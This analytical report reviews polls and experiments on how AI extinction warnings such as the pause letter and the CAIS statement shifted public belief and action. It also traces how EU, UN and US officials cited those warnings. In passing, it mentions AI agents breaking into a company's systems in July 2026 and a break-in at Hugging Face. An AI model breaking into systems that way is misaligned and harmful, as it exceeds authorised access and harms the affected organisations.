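The September polls all came out within about three weeks of Coxon's resignation, when attention to the warnings was near its height. Any rise they show could fade by winter, as the surge in searches for "AI extinction" did in 2023.

Later polls need to repeat the same question to show whether opinion moved more in 2026. On 5 November, YouGov asked *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), which it had also asked in April, when 46% expected negative effects and 31% positive ones. This question measures general opinion of AI, which is a poor substitute for fear of extinction because the two did not move together in early 2025.

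Later events, including the White House accord with AI companies and the new US–China dialogue, could also affect the answers if the extinction question were asked again. If concern has fallen since September, people may have forgotten the warnings, or they may feel reassured that governments are acting on them.

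## What do experiments show about people who read expert warnings?

People who read headlines about AI causing human extinction rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who read none. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found this in two experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They found no consistent sign that the headlines made people less worried about the harms AI already causes. They chose at random who read the headlines, so the release of ChatGPT can't explain the difference.

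There is much less evidence that warnings lead anyone to act. When Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them do something about AI, messages about extinction scored lowest. In the June 2026 poll that Jain reported, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but hardly any of them put AI among their top two issues.

### How far the headlines moved people

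Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three studies in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part more than once. They preregistered all three studies, filing their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them afterwards to suit the results.

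In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five headlines and the opening lines of each article. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another about its present harms, and another about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style.

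For the main question, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given outcome. The extinction headlines raised the average rating for existential risks by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. An increase of that size would result if about one reader in four moved up one step and the rest didn't change.

In June, Hoes and Gilardi also used a scale from 1 to 10, and the rating rose by 0.31. That was about 3% of the scale's nine-step range, while the numerically smaller rise on the five-point scale was about 6% of its four-step range.

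The ten-point result is also weaker statistically. Its P-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, was 0.04, and researchers usually treat anything under 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would fall under 0.05 by luck even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the P-value rose to 0.25, so the ten-point result could easily be luck. Both five-point results remained statistically significant after the correction.

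The result on the ten-point scale doesn't contradict the others. Its margin of error, calculated from the uncorrected P-value, runs from almost nothing to about 0.6 points, or nearly 7% of the scale, so the effect could be proportionally as large as the one on the five-point scale.

A bigger problem is that people answering the question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this possibility after the February study and added separate questions about each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. However, the effects on existential risk they report in the text are only for the original question. Someone who raised her rating may have come to think catastrophe more likely, or may only have realised how serious people think it could be.

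The experiments are also an imperfect guide to the CAIS statement's effects. Reading five headlines in a row is more exposure than most people got on 30 May 2023, though the control group had also lived through that year's warnings.

### Does the effect last?

Hoes and Gilardi's article has no follow-up survey. The closest substitute is an experiment on a different worry about AI, its effect on jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly chose some to read an invented politician's statement on how AI and automation would affect the economy. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing, to ensure they had read it properly.

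People who read a pessimistic statement were 6.7 percentage points more likely to want politicians to intervene. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups. With about 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference would be about five points, so they would probably have detected an effect of the original size but might have missed an effect half that size.

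Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys and may have drawn people's attention away from AI, but there is always other news. If a text that people had to study carefully had no visible effect after two months, a headline about the CAIS statement probably had even less effect.

### Did the headlines distract from present harms?

Totals of searches, followers and grants from 2023 gave little support to the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but they couldn't show how reading a warning affects people. Hoes and Gilardi tested this directly by having people read the extinction headlines and then asking them about AI's present harms.

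| Change after extinction headlines | Study | Scale | Change | P-value | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
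| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings for present harms rose, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. Only one rise was still statistically significant after the correction, but it suggests that reading about extinction can make people more suspicious of AI in general, including of what it does now.

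The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened. Its corrected P-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The critics could fairly cite this result, since missing the cut-off by so little is not a good reason to dismiss it.

The June study gives reason to doubt the May result. With a larger sample, Hoes and Gilardi found a rise of 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a fall of 0.42 in that sample is very unlikely. The May and June results differ by more than sampling error would usually produce, so differences between the studies may have mattered. Half of the May participants were British, and every May participant rated one randomly chosen present harm, while the June participants rated all of them.

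Hoes describes the findings more cautiously than the article's title does. In a University of Zurich press release, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, a claim about as strong as the data can support.

However, the experiment can't settle the argument about limited attention, because participants can give both extinction and biased hiring software a 9 on a rating scale. A parliamentary committee member with limited time has to choose between them. Asking participants to divide 100 hours of committee time between the two would be a closer test.

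According to their methods section, Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank risks by impact and, in May, also by likelihood. They also asked whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in May, whether they supported AI governance and policies. The article's text does not include these results, so it provides evidence about what people believe but not about what they want done.

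One of the June findings is a reason for caution about rating scales in general. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, which is reasonable. But they rated the impact of both about the same, even though they were asked to assume the outcome had happened. Few people can believe that human extinction would matter no more than misinformation. They may have given a high score to anything that sounded serious, or thought about which outcome they could picture affecting them. Either way, their answers don't reflect how much worse extinction would be.

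### Smaller studies of articles, arguments and a talk

Other researchers have found larger changes in belief, but with designs that can't show what caused them.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, showed news items to seven groups of 50 Americans. Several items were about a pause in AI development, including a CNN interview in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for one and a Time essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called for a complete shutdown. Participants estimated the chance of extinction and rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing the items. The average estimate rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

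The study had no control group. If the Observatory had shown people a documentary about asteroids and then asked about extinction again, reported concern about asteroids would very likely have risen too. People had just been thinking about the subject and could guess what interested the researchers. Some may also have been persuaded, but this design can't distinguish them from people who were being polite.

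The answers people gave the Observatory before they saw the videos or articles are in some ways more informative, since nothing had prompted them. When asked to name three possible causes of extinction in the next century, about 6.9% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12.3% did in April 2023. That is an increase of 78%, not 178% as the Observatory reports. The Observatory suggests that news coverage of ChatGPT was the reason, but the pause letter also came out between the two rounds, so this comparison has the same problem as the polls.

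AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in September 2024, has a comparison condition. Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked about 570 Americans, over four rounds, how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then showed each person one of eleven arguments and repeated the question. For comparison, one of the eleven was a dummy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its content was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

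In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. If exactly 100 people went up and 75 went down, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points for the real arguments. The dummy argument, which was about music, raised estimates less than most of the real arguments but more than two of them, and people found it the third most compelling. Grace describes the poll as "small and scrappy", and with about 45 people for each argument, the ranking is mostly noise. Still, if the dummy can raise estimates more than some real arguments, a change of a few points is weak evidence that anyone followed the reasoning.

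Counterarguments seemed to matter more. In an early round, Grace and Young listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the objections, estimates went up overall. News stories about the CAIS statement often quoted a critic, so the statement may have affected newspaper readers less than people who read it alone. But the early round had just 40 people, and Grace and Young didn't assign people to the two versions at random.

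*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the most recent of these studies. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

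The audience was unusual. Its average answer before Soares spoke was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% on a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. People at the talk may also have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who was one of the study's two authors, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the average would overstate the talk's effect.

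Even so, 61% of the 89 gave the same answer after an hour of discussion. The changes were concentrated among newcomers:

| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

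The pattern makes sense, because people who have already heard the arguments have less reason to change their minds when they hear them again. It would also help explain why polls moved so little after the later statements, when more people had already heard such warnings. But the expert row consists of only two people who changed their answers, and people who attend a lecture about AI extinction may not respond as the general public would.

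*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning the arguments makes experts worry, or because worried experts go and learn the arguments. At Harvard, by contrast, newcomers and self-described experts gave similar estimates before the talk.

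### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The organisers of all four statements worked hard to collect famous names. None of these studies tested whether the names persuaded the public, which would require keeping a warning the same while randomly varying who gave it or how many experts agreed.

YouGov ran the closest test in April 2023, when it randomly gave each of 1,000 Americans one of three versions of a question about a six-month AI pause. One version didn't mention the open letter calling for the pause. Another kept the original wording, which said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and gave their reason. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened beneficial research. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question that month, but wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. It left out the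 number because people may take a long list of signatories as a hint about the answer the pollster wants.

| Wording of the pause question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the letter (YouGov) | 57% | 22% |
| Signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders (YouGov) | 61% | 19% |
| The same, with critics' objections (YouGov) | 60% | 20% |
| Signed by some technology leaders, others disagree (Rethink Priorities) | 51% | 25% |

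Support was four points higher in the version that mentioned the 1,000 leaders. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on that difference is about 7.5 points before accounting for weighting, so the names may have had no effect. YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per version to detect a four-point effect reliably. The version with the names also gave the signatories' reason for wanting a pause, so even a clear difference couldn't have been attributed to the names alone.

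Critics' objections also made almost no difference, which seems at odds with the AI Impacts result. This may be because YouGov's critics were anonymous, while the signatories were "technology leaders". In the Rethink Priorities version, both sides were technology leaders, and support was nine points lower than in YouGov's version with critics. People who know little about AI may side with experts who seem united, but take no side when experts disagree.

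This is only a guess, because the nine-point gap is between the results of two pollsters who recruited and adjusted their samples differently. If it is right, the statements' effect on the public depended heavily on whether journalists also quoted well-known researchers who disagreed. A survey could test this cheaply by randomly showing each person in one large sample one of the two wordings.

In the AI Impacts survey, the argument from expert opinion was the worst of the eleven at raising people's estimates of extinction risk. This surprised Grace, because campaigners use it constantly. A commenter on the report had a good explanation. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, but their own estimates had started at an average of 24%, so those who trusted the experts should generally have lowered theirs.

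The CAIS statement avoids this problem because it gives no number. A reader who assumes that hundreds of professors would sign it only if they thought extinction was quite likely might raise their own estimate of the risk. If a journalist then reports that a typical AI researcher puts the chance at 5%, the same reader might lower their estimate again.

The Existential Risk Observatory found that items from outlets people trusted had larger effects. Awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction rose in 52% of people given the Economist item, compared with around 30% for the two Fox News items. But the Observatory didn't show the same item under different logos, so the items' content may explain the difference. The Fox News video, for example, was about the White House's response to concerns over AI, a different message from an essay demanding a shutdown. With 50 people in each group, the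 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points.

### From belief to action

Many more people say they will act than actually do. At the end of their experiment on AI and jobs, Battiston and colleagues offered people a choice of real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. Part of the gap is due to inconvenience, because the survey company allowed a link to the petition only on the final screen.

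The pessimistic statement also had no significant effect on whether people were willing to sign, a very small step, although it had made them more likely to want politicians to act. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about three points. If extinction warnings work the same way, a rise in concern after a statement would be a poor guide to how many letters a legislator will receive.

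Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which warnings would lead people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Superintelligence Statement came out, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Using maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), they showed each person four messages at a time and asked which were most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

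MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages. This is an advantage over asking them to rate each message, because people will give everything a high score, as Hoes and Gilardi's impact ratings showed.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst on average. The abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

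A message can rank low and still be effective. Imagine that a message about jobs would get 12% of people to sign a petition, and one about extinction would get 11%. If most people find the jobs message slightly more persuasive, they will pick it nearly every time the two appear together, and extinction could finish far behind despite being almost as effective. Alternatively, no message might get more than 1% to sign. MaxDiff can't distinguish these cases, because it has no comparison group that saw no message and doesn't require participants to act. Most of the people in Battiston and colleagues' study who said they were willing to sign never did, so people's predictions of what would move them deserve some scepticism.

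Three messages are also a small sample of what campaigners might write about extinction, and a different set might have scored better. The mental health theme, for example, had a low average largely because of one odd message about an AI therapist. Without that message, the theme scored around zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to promote a strategy of talking about jobs and children first. They had an interest in the result, but it isn't obvious which result they would have preferred. They say that early warnings of extinction moved them to act, and that their conclusion will seem counterintuitive to others like them.

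The researchers' explanation is less convincing than their result. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they haven't experienced, but concede that they have no direct evidence for this in the case of AI. Avoidance of death can't be the main reason, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale, and they did better than messages about existential risk. Lack of experience fits better, because most people have at least seen pictures of what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima.

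The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* similarly argues that campaigners can win over parliamentarians with warnings about extinction, but that such warnings are the wrong way to build public pressure. It cites as reassuring Hoes and Gilardi's finding that the warnings don't reduce concern about nearer harms. A warning can slightly raise belief in a catastrophe and still be a poor way to get people to write letters, so the two findings are compatible.

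Jain's poll shows how weakly voters' beliefs about AI risk can be connected to their priorities. In the poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. The Argument, which published the poll, reported that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI, so only about 2% did both.

This means that about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures uncertain, but people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to vote based on AI.

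Respondents could choose only two issues, and some may have put the cost of living and healthcare first and AI third, so the poll's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Jain's explanation is that the danger will stay theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls did little to predict how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court had overturned Roe v. Wade. The poll took place before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't show whether such an incident was enough to change voters' priorities.

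Some of the 27% may also not have meant it, just as YouGov's respondents in 2023 reported concern about extinction very readily.

### Why some people reject the CAIS statement

Of these studies, only Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked people to explain their reaction to a statement in their own words. In 2023, it showed the CAIS statement to 1,101 Americans on Prolific, and 342 disagreed. Researchers then sorted their explanations by theme and could assign an explanation to more than one.

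| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, rather than to the claim that AI is dangerous. One person wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change, which isn't in the statement. People who objected on these grounds may well support regulating AI, and would have agreed with a milder sentence.

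The objection was more common among younger people. Of those below the median age of 30, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of those above it. This would help explain why young Americans were both more concerned about extinction from AI and more likely to disagree with the CAIS statement.

Rethink Priorities suggests that the comparison with nuclear war could provoke a backlash, though it notes that people may object to the comparison without becoming less concerned about AI. An experiment could test this by showing half of a sample the full sentence and the other half a version that stops before "alongside". If the shorter version made more people want action on AI, the Center for AI Safety would have lost some public support by including its most memorable phrase. The phrase may still have been worth including for its effect on the researchers and officials the Center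 most wanted to reach.

The reasons people give aren't always their real ones. Someone who dislikes being told to panic may cite climate change because it is a respectable answer. The sample also wasn't weighted to match the population, so the percentages are rough.

Several of the objections depended on what AI could do in 2023. One person wrote that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. Others were sure that a computer only does what someone has programmed it to do. These positions are harder to hold after AI agents broke into a company's systems in July 2026. Repeating the study would show whether people have dropped them or found new reasons to disagree.

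## Who in government, parliaments and the United Nations cited the statements?

Officials in Europe and at the United Nations cited the pause letter and the CAIS statement within weeks of their release. But none of the officials in the table below asked for a pause, and much of what they asked for was already under way. Most senators and diplomats who mentioned extinction that summer referred to "experts" or AI's "creators" in general, so it isn't clear which warning they had in mind.

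| Date in 2023 | Who | Statement | How they used it | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | 12 members of the European Parliament | Pause letter | Named it and agreed with part of it | Rules for large general-purpose models, a global summit |
| 12 June | António Guterres, UN Secretary-General | CAIS statement | Paraphrased it | A code of conduct for online platforms, an advisory body on AI |
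| 18 July | Guterres, at the Security Council | Probably the CAIS statement | Echoed it | A new UN body for AI |
| 25 July | Richard Blumenthal, US senator | Unclear | Mentioned experts' warnings of extinction | A regulatory agency, licences for high-risk AI |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission | CAIS statement | Quoted it in full | Quick adoption of the EU's AI Act, a global expert panel |

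### The European Parliament's answer to the pause letter

Twelve members of the European Parliament replied to the pause letter 19 days after newspapers first reported it. All were working on EU legislation on AI, according to Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). They titled their reply a call to action from the European Parliament (2023), although they were writing as individual members. They came from five political groups and included both co-rapporteurs, who were responsible for steering the AI Act through Parliament.

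The 12 members wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they took to be its "core message", that AI needed "significant political attention". But the letter's signatories had asked for a pause, which the 12 members didn't support.

Instead, the members said they were determined to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. They also asked von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit on AI, and asked companies to be more open with regulators.

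The Future of Life Institute wrote in its newsletter that its letter had "spurred on" the 12 members. The members gave a different main reason, writing that the arrival of powerful AI, public access to it and a year of rapid improvement had prompted them to reflect on their work, and that "in this spirit" they had taken note of the letter. Fox News quoted co-rapporteur Dragoş Tudorache as calling the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but "another signal" that the issue needed political attention.

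The Next Web reported that the AI Act had also been in draft for nearly two years, and that a parliamentary committee hoped to agree on a common position by 26 April, nine days after the reply. The members would probably have written some rules for foundation models without the pause letter. The letter is more likely to have prompted their request for a summit, because they didn't need a summit to finish the Act. But the letter's signatories hadn't asked for one.

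The institute's newsletter lists two other official uses of the letter that April. The heads of three international standards organisations cited it when they urged companies and civil society to help write technical standards. Members of the US Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee and their witnesses discussed it at a hearing on AI in defence. The newsletter presents this as impact, but doesn't mention whether anyone at the hearing wanted a pause.

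### How Guterres changed the comparison with nuclear war

UN Secretary-General Guterres referred to the CAIS statement, without naming it, at a press briefing 13 days after its release. He said that scientists and experts had called AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", according to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. An Associated Press reporter then asked him about the letter "signed by 350 of the top scientists", and he didn't correct her.

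This was a loose paraphrase, because making the risk from AI a priority alongside nuclear war doesn't mean the two risks are equally large. A health minister can make both cancer and road accidents a priority without thinking they kill the same number of people.

The press then changed the claim again. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) attributed the comparison to Guterres in its headline and first sentence, although Guterres had attributed it to the scientists. In two weeks, the CAIS statement about priorities had become a warning from the head of the UN that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war. People who first heard the warning from Guterres may not have known that it was based on the CAIS statement.

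The briefing was mainly about hate speech and disinformation online. Guterres was presenting a policy brief for a voluntary code of conduct for governments and online platforms. His staff probably hadn't written the brief in the 13 days since the CAIS statement. He said that experts' warnings should be taken seriously but "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing".

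He described his plans for AI when the Associated Press reporter asked whether the UN should bring world leaders together to discuss it. He replied that one country had already announced a summit and that the UN would not compete with it. Instead, he would appoint a scientific advisory board within days and create an advisory body on AI after a UN summit in September. He also favoured an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but said only member states could set one up.

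The CAIS statement may have encouraged Guterres, but it wasn't his only source. He said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently met the UN's senior managers, and another reporter mentioned that OpenAI had made its own proposal for a UN agency. Altman was one of the CAIS statement's most famous signatories, but Guterres would have heard his case for regulation even if the statement had never appeared.

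Guterres later set up the advisory body. In *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he began with the year's "extraordinary advance" in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators. He recalled watching an AI-generated video of himself giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he doesn't speak.

### Extinction at the Security Council

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023, with Britain in the chair. The verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), contains speeches by three invited briefers and all 15 members. None of the 18 speakers named the pause letter or the CAIS statement.

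Only one speaker used the word "extinction". Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the CAIS statement himself, said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI. Three other speakers used the word "existential":

- Guterres said that the creators of generative AI had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He welcomed calls for a new UN body, with the IAEA and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) among its models.
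- Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that countries should negotiate a treaty if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk. He evidently didn't think the warnings were enough evidence on their own.
- Ecuador's ambassador used the word for the "robotization of conflicts". Later in his speech, though, he asked how people could ensure that AI's discoveries would "serve us rather than destroy us".

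Three speeches may echo the pause letter. Mozambique's minister said that some AI models had capabilities "that surpass the understanding and control of their creators", which resembles the letter's complaint about digital minds that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. Albania's ambassador said that "some, more alarmist" people had warned of risks to civilisation, and the letter includes a question about losing control of civilisation. But both ideas were common in newspapers by July, so the speechwriters could have picked them up elsewhere. China's ambassador said that humankind must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", which could be an echo of the letter or an ordinary metaphor.

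The Council's record also shows why extinction language needs to be counted carefully. A search for "extinction" finds one of the 18 speakers, and adding "existential" brings the total to four. One of the four is Ecuador's ambassador, whose remark about robots in war matches the search, although his later question is a better reason to include him. Adding Albania's remark makes five. All of these totals are defensible, so a count for Congress or the European Parliament would need a published list of search terms and a reader to check each match.

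A count would also need to cover all speeches on AI, because mentions of extinction can increase while their share falls, as with news coverage. Even a count that avoided these problems couldn't separate the effect of the statements from that of ChatGPT unless it was broken down by week.

Governments did not agree that AI threatened humanity. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, spoke of minimising "the risks to humanity" and announced an AI safety summit for the autumn. Neither he nor the American representative mentioned extinction. Brazil's ambassador thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security issue. Russia's ambassador questioned why the Council was discussing AI at all and opposed any supranational body to oversee it.

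Some governments had raised the subject years before the statements. The United Arab Emirates said it and Switzerland had asked Guterres five years earlier to set up a group on digital technology, and China said it had hosted an informal Council meeting on emerging technologies in 2021. Guterres himself had told the General Assembly six years before that AI would have a "dramatic impact" on development, work and society. The statements may have helped make AI urgent enough for a formal debate, but so did ChatGPT, which Guterres mentioned by name.

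### The whole sentence in von der Leyen's speech

The clearest citation came on 13 September 2023, when European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read out the CAIS statement word for word in her annual policy speech to the European Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", without naming the Center for AI Safety.

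She then proposed a global framework for AI with three parts. The first was to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. The second was a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, similar to the IPCC, which summarises climate science for governments. The third was to guide innovation, partly by opening Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups so they could train their models. She also wanted minimum global standards for the safe and ethical use of AI.

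None of these proposals clearly came from the CAIS statement. Von der Leyen said in the speech that she had promised a law on AI in her 2019 political guidelines. The European Parliament had already approved its version of the AI Act in June, by 499 votes to 28, so she hardly needed the threat of extinction to persuade its members. The idea of a panel like the IPCC wasn't new either, since Guterres had mentioned the IPCC as a model two months earlier. Giving companies access to supercomputers is an odd response to a warning about extinction, because it helps them build AI faster.

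She could attach the CAIS statement to all three because it contains no request of its own, whereas a politician who quotes the pause letter has to explain whether she supports a pause. Without a request, the CAIS statement was easy to cite, but its influence is very hard to trace because no particular policy would count as doing what the signatories asked.

### Congress before and after the CAIS statement

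On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the CAIS statement, a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law questioned Altman; Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had signed the pause letter; and an IBM executive. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that the hearing opened with a warning about disinformation, growing inequality and the exploitation of personal data. ChatGPT had written the warning, and it was delivered in a software clone of the voice of the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal.

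The same subcommittee met again on 25 July, eight weeks after the CAIS statement. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal now spoke of dangers that included "potentially even human extinction". He said that many experts besides the three witnesses had mentioned an existential threat.

Blumenthal had raised the subject before the CAIS statement, so the statement may not explain this change. In May he read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. By July he was clearly taking the threat more literally.

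The witnesses had also changed. In July they were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, all known for warning about advanced AI. Blumenthal said their written testimony had reinforced people's fears. He also said the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that the "science fiction image" of a machine out of control held people's attention. His remark about extinction could therefore have come from the CAIS statement, the testimony, his voters or all three.

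Bengio had signed the CAIS statement but didn't cite it in his opening testimony. He quoted what Altman had told the subcommittee in May to make the point that AI could go terribly wrong. A signed statement is useful to someone who can't hear from the signatories in person, but the Senate could invite them to testify. The statements may have influenced Congress by making some researchers better known and more likely to be invited, but testing this would require the subcommittee's own account of how it chose its witnesses.

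The other senators who made opening remarks in July had different priorities. Josh Hawley listed workers, children, consumers and national security, and said that the "true nightmare" was a few corporations controlling AI. Amy Klobuchar was most interested in elections, and Blumenthal's first question was also about them. Even Blumenthal followed his remark about extinction by calling job loss potentially one of the worst nightmares.

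Blumenthal wanted a regulatory agency, licences for companies developing high-risk AI, independent testing, and transparency rules. Altman had already recommended a licensing agency at the May hearing, before the CAIS statement, and Blumenthal described his own proposals as "building on our previous hearing".

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine forums on AI between September and December 2023, one of which had "doomsday scenarios" in its title. That title shows that extinction had reached the Senate's agenda by the end of the year. But the forums took place behind closed doors, so there is no public transcript to search for either statement. Some participants published written remarks, but these show only what they planned to say, not how senators responded.

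### What does a citation prove?

A citation proves that the speaker or speechwriter had come across the text and thought it useful, but not that the text changed a decision, because people also cite things that support what they already want to do.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a statement changed a minister's policy. If it did, there is a 90% chance that she will cite it. If she had already settled on the policy, she might still cite it to make her speech more persuasive, with a chance of, say, 60%. After hearing her cite the statement, the observer should raise the 20% to:

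(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

So the citation only raises the chance from 20% to 27%. The same calculation would give 69% if a minister who didn't need the statement had just a 10% chance of citing it. A citation is strong evidence only if the speaker would otherwise have had little reason to make it. Von der Leyen had good reason to make it anyway, because a warning from hundreds of experts makes any AI policy sound more urgent.

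It also matters who is speaking. If Ted Lieu, who signed the CAIS statement, quotes it in a speech to Congress, he is repeating a view he already held.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He thinks the threshold for AI should be extremely low, because it could kill eight billion people, and that leaders should listen when experts warn of a risk. On this view, an official could reasonably quote the CAIS statement while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. Guterres seems to have been close to this position when he said that he took the warnings seriously but that harm was already happening.

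The lack of a citation is also weak evidence that a statement had no influence. A minister may change her mind after reading a statement and never mention it, perhaps because she finds the word "extinction" embarrassing.

Better evidence would be officials adopting a request that could only have come from the statement, or changing a draft after reading it. The pause letter made such a request, but the officials in Europe who answered the letter didn't adopt it.

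### Did officials talk about extinction only after the letters?

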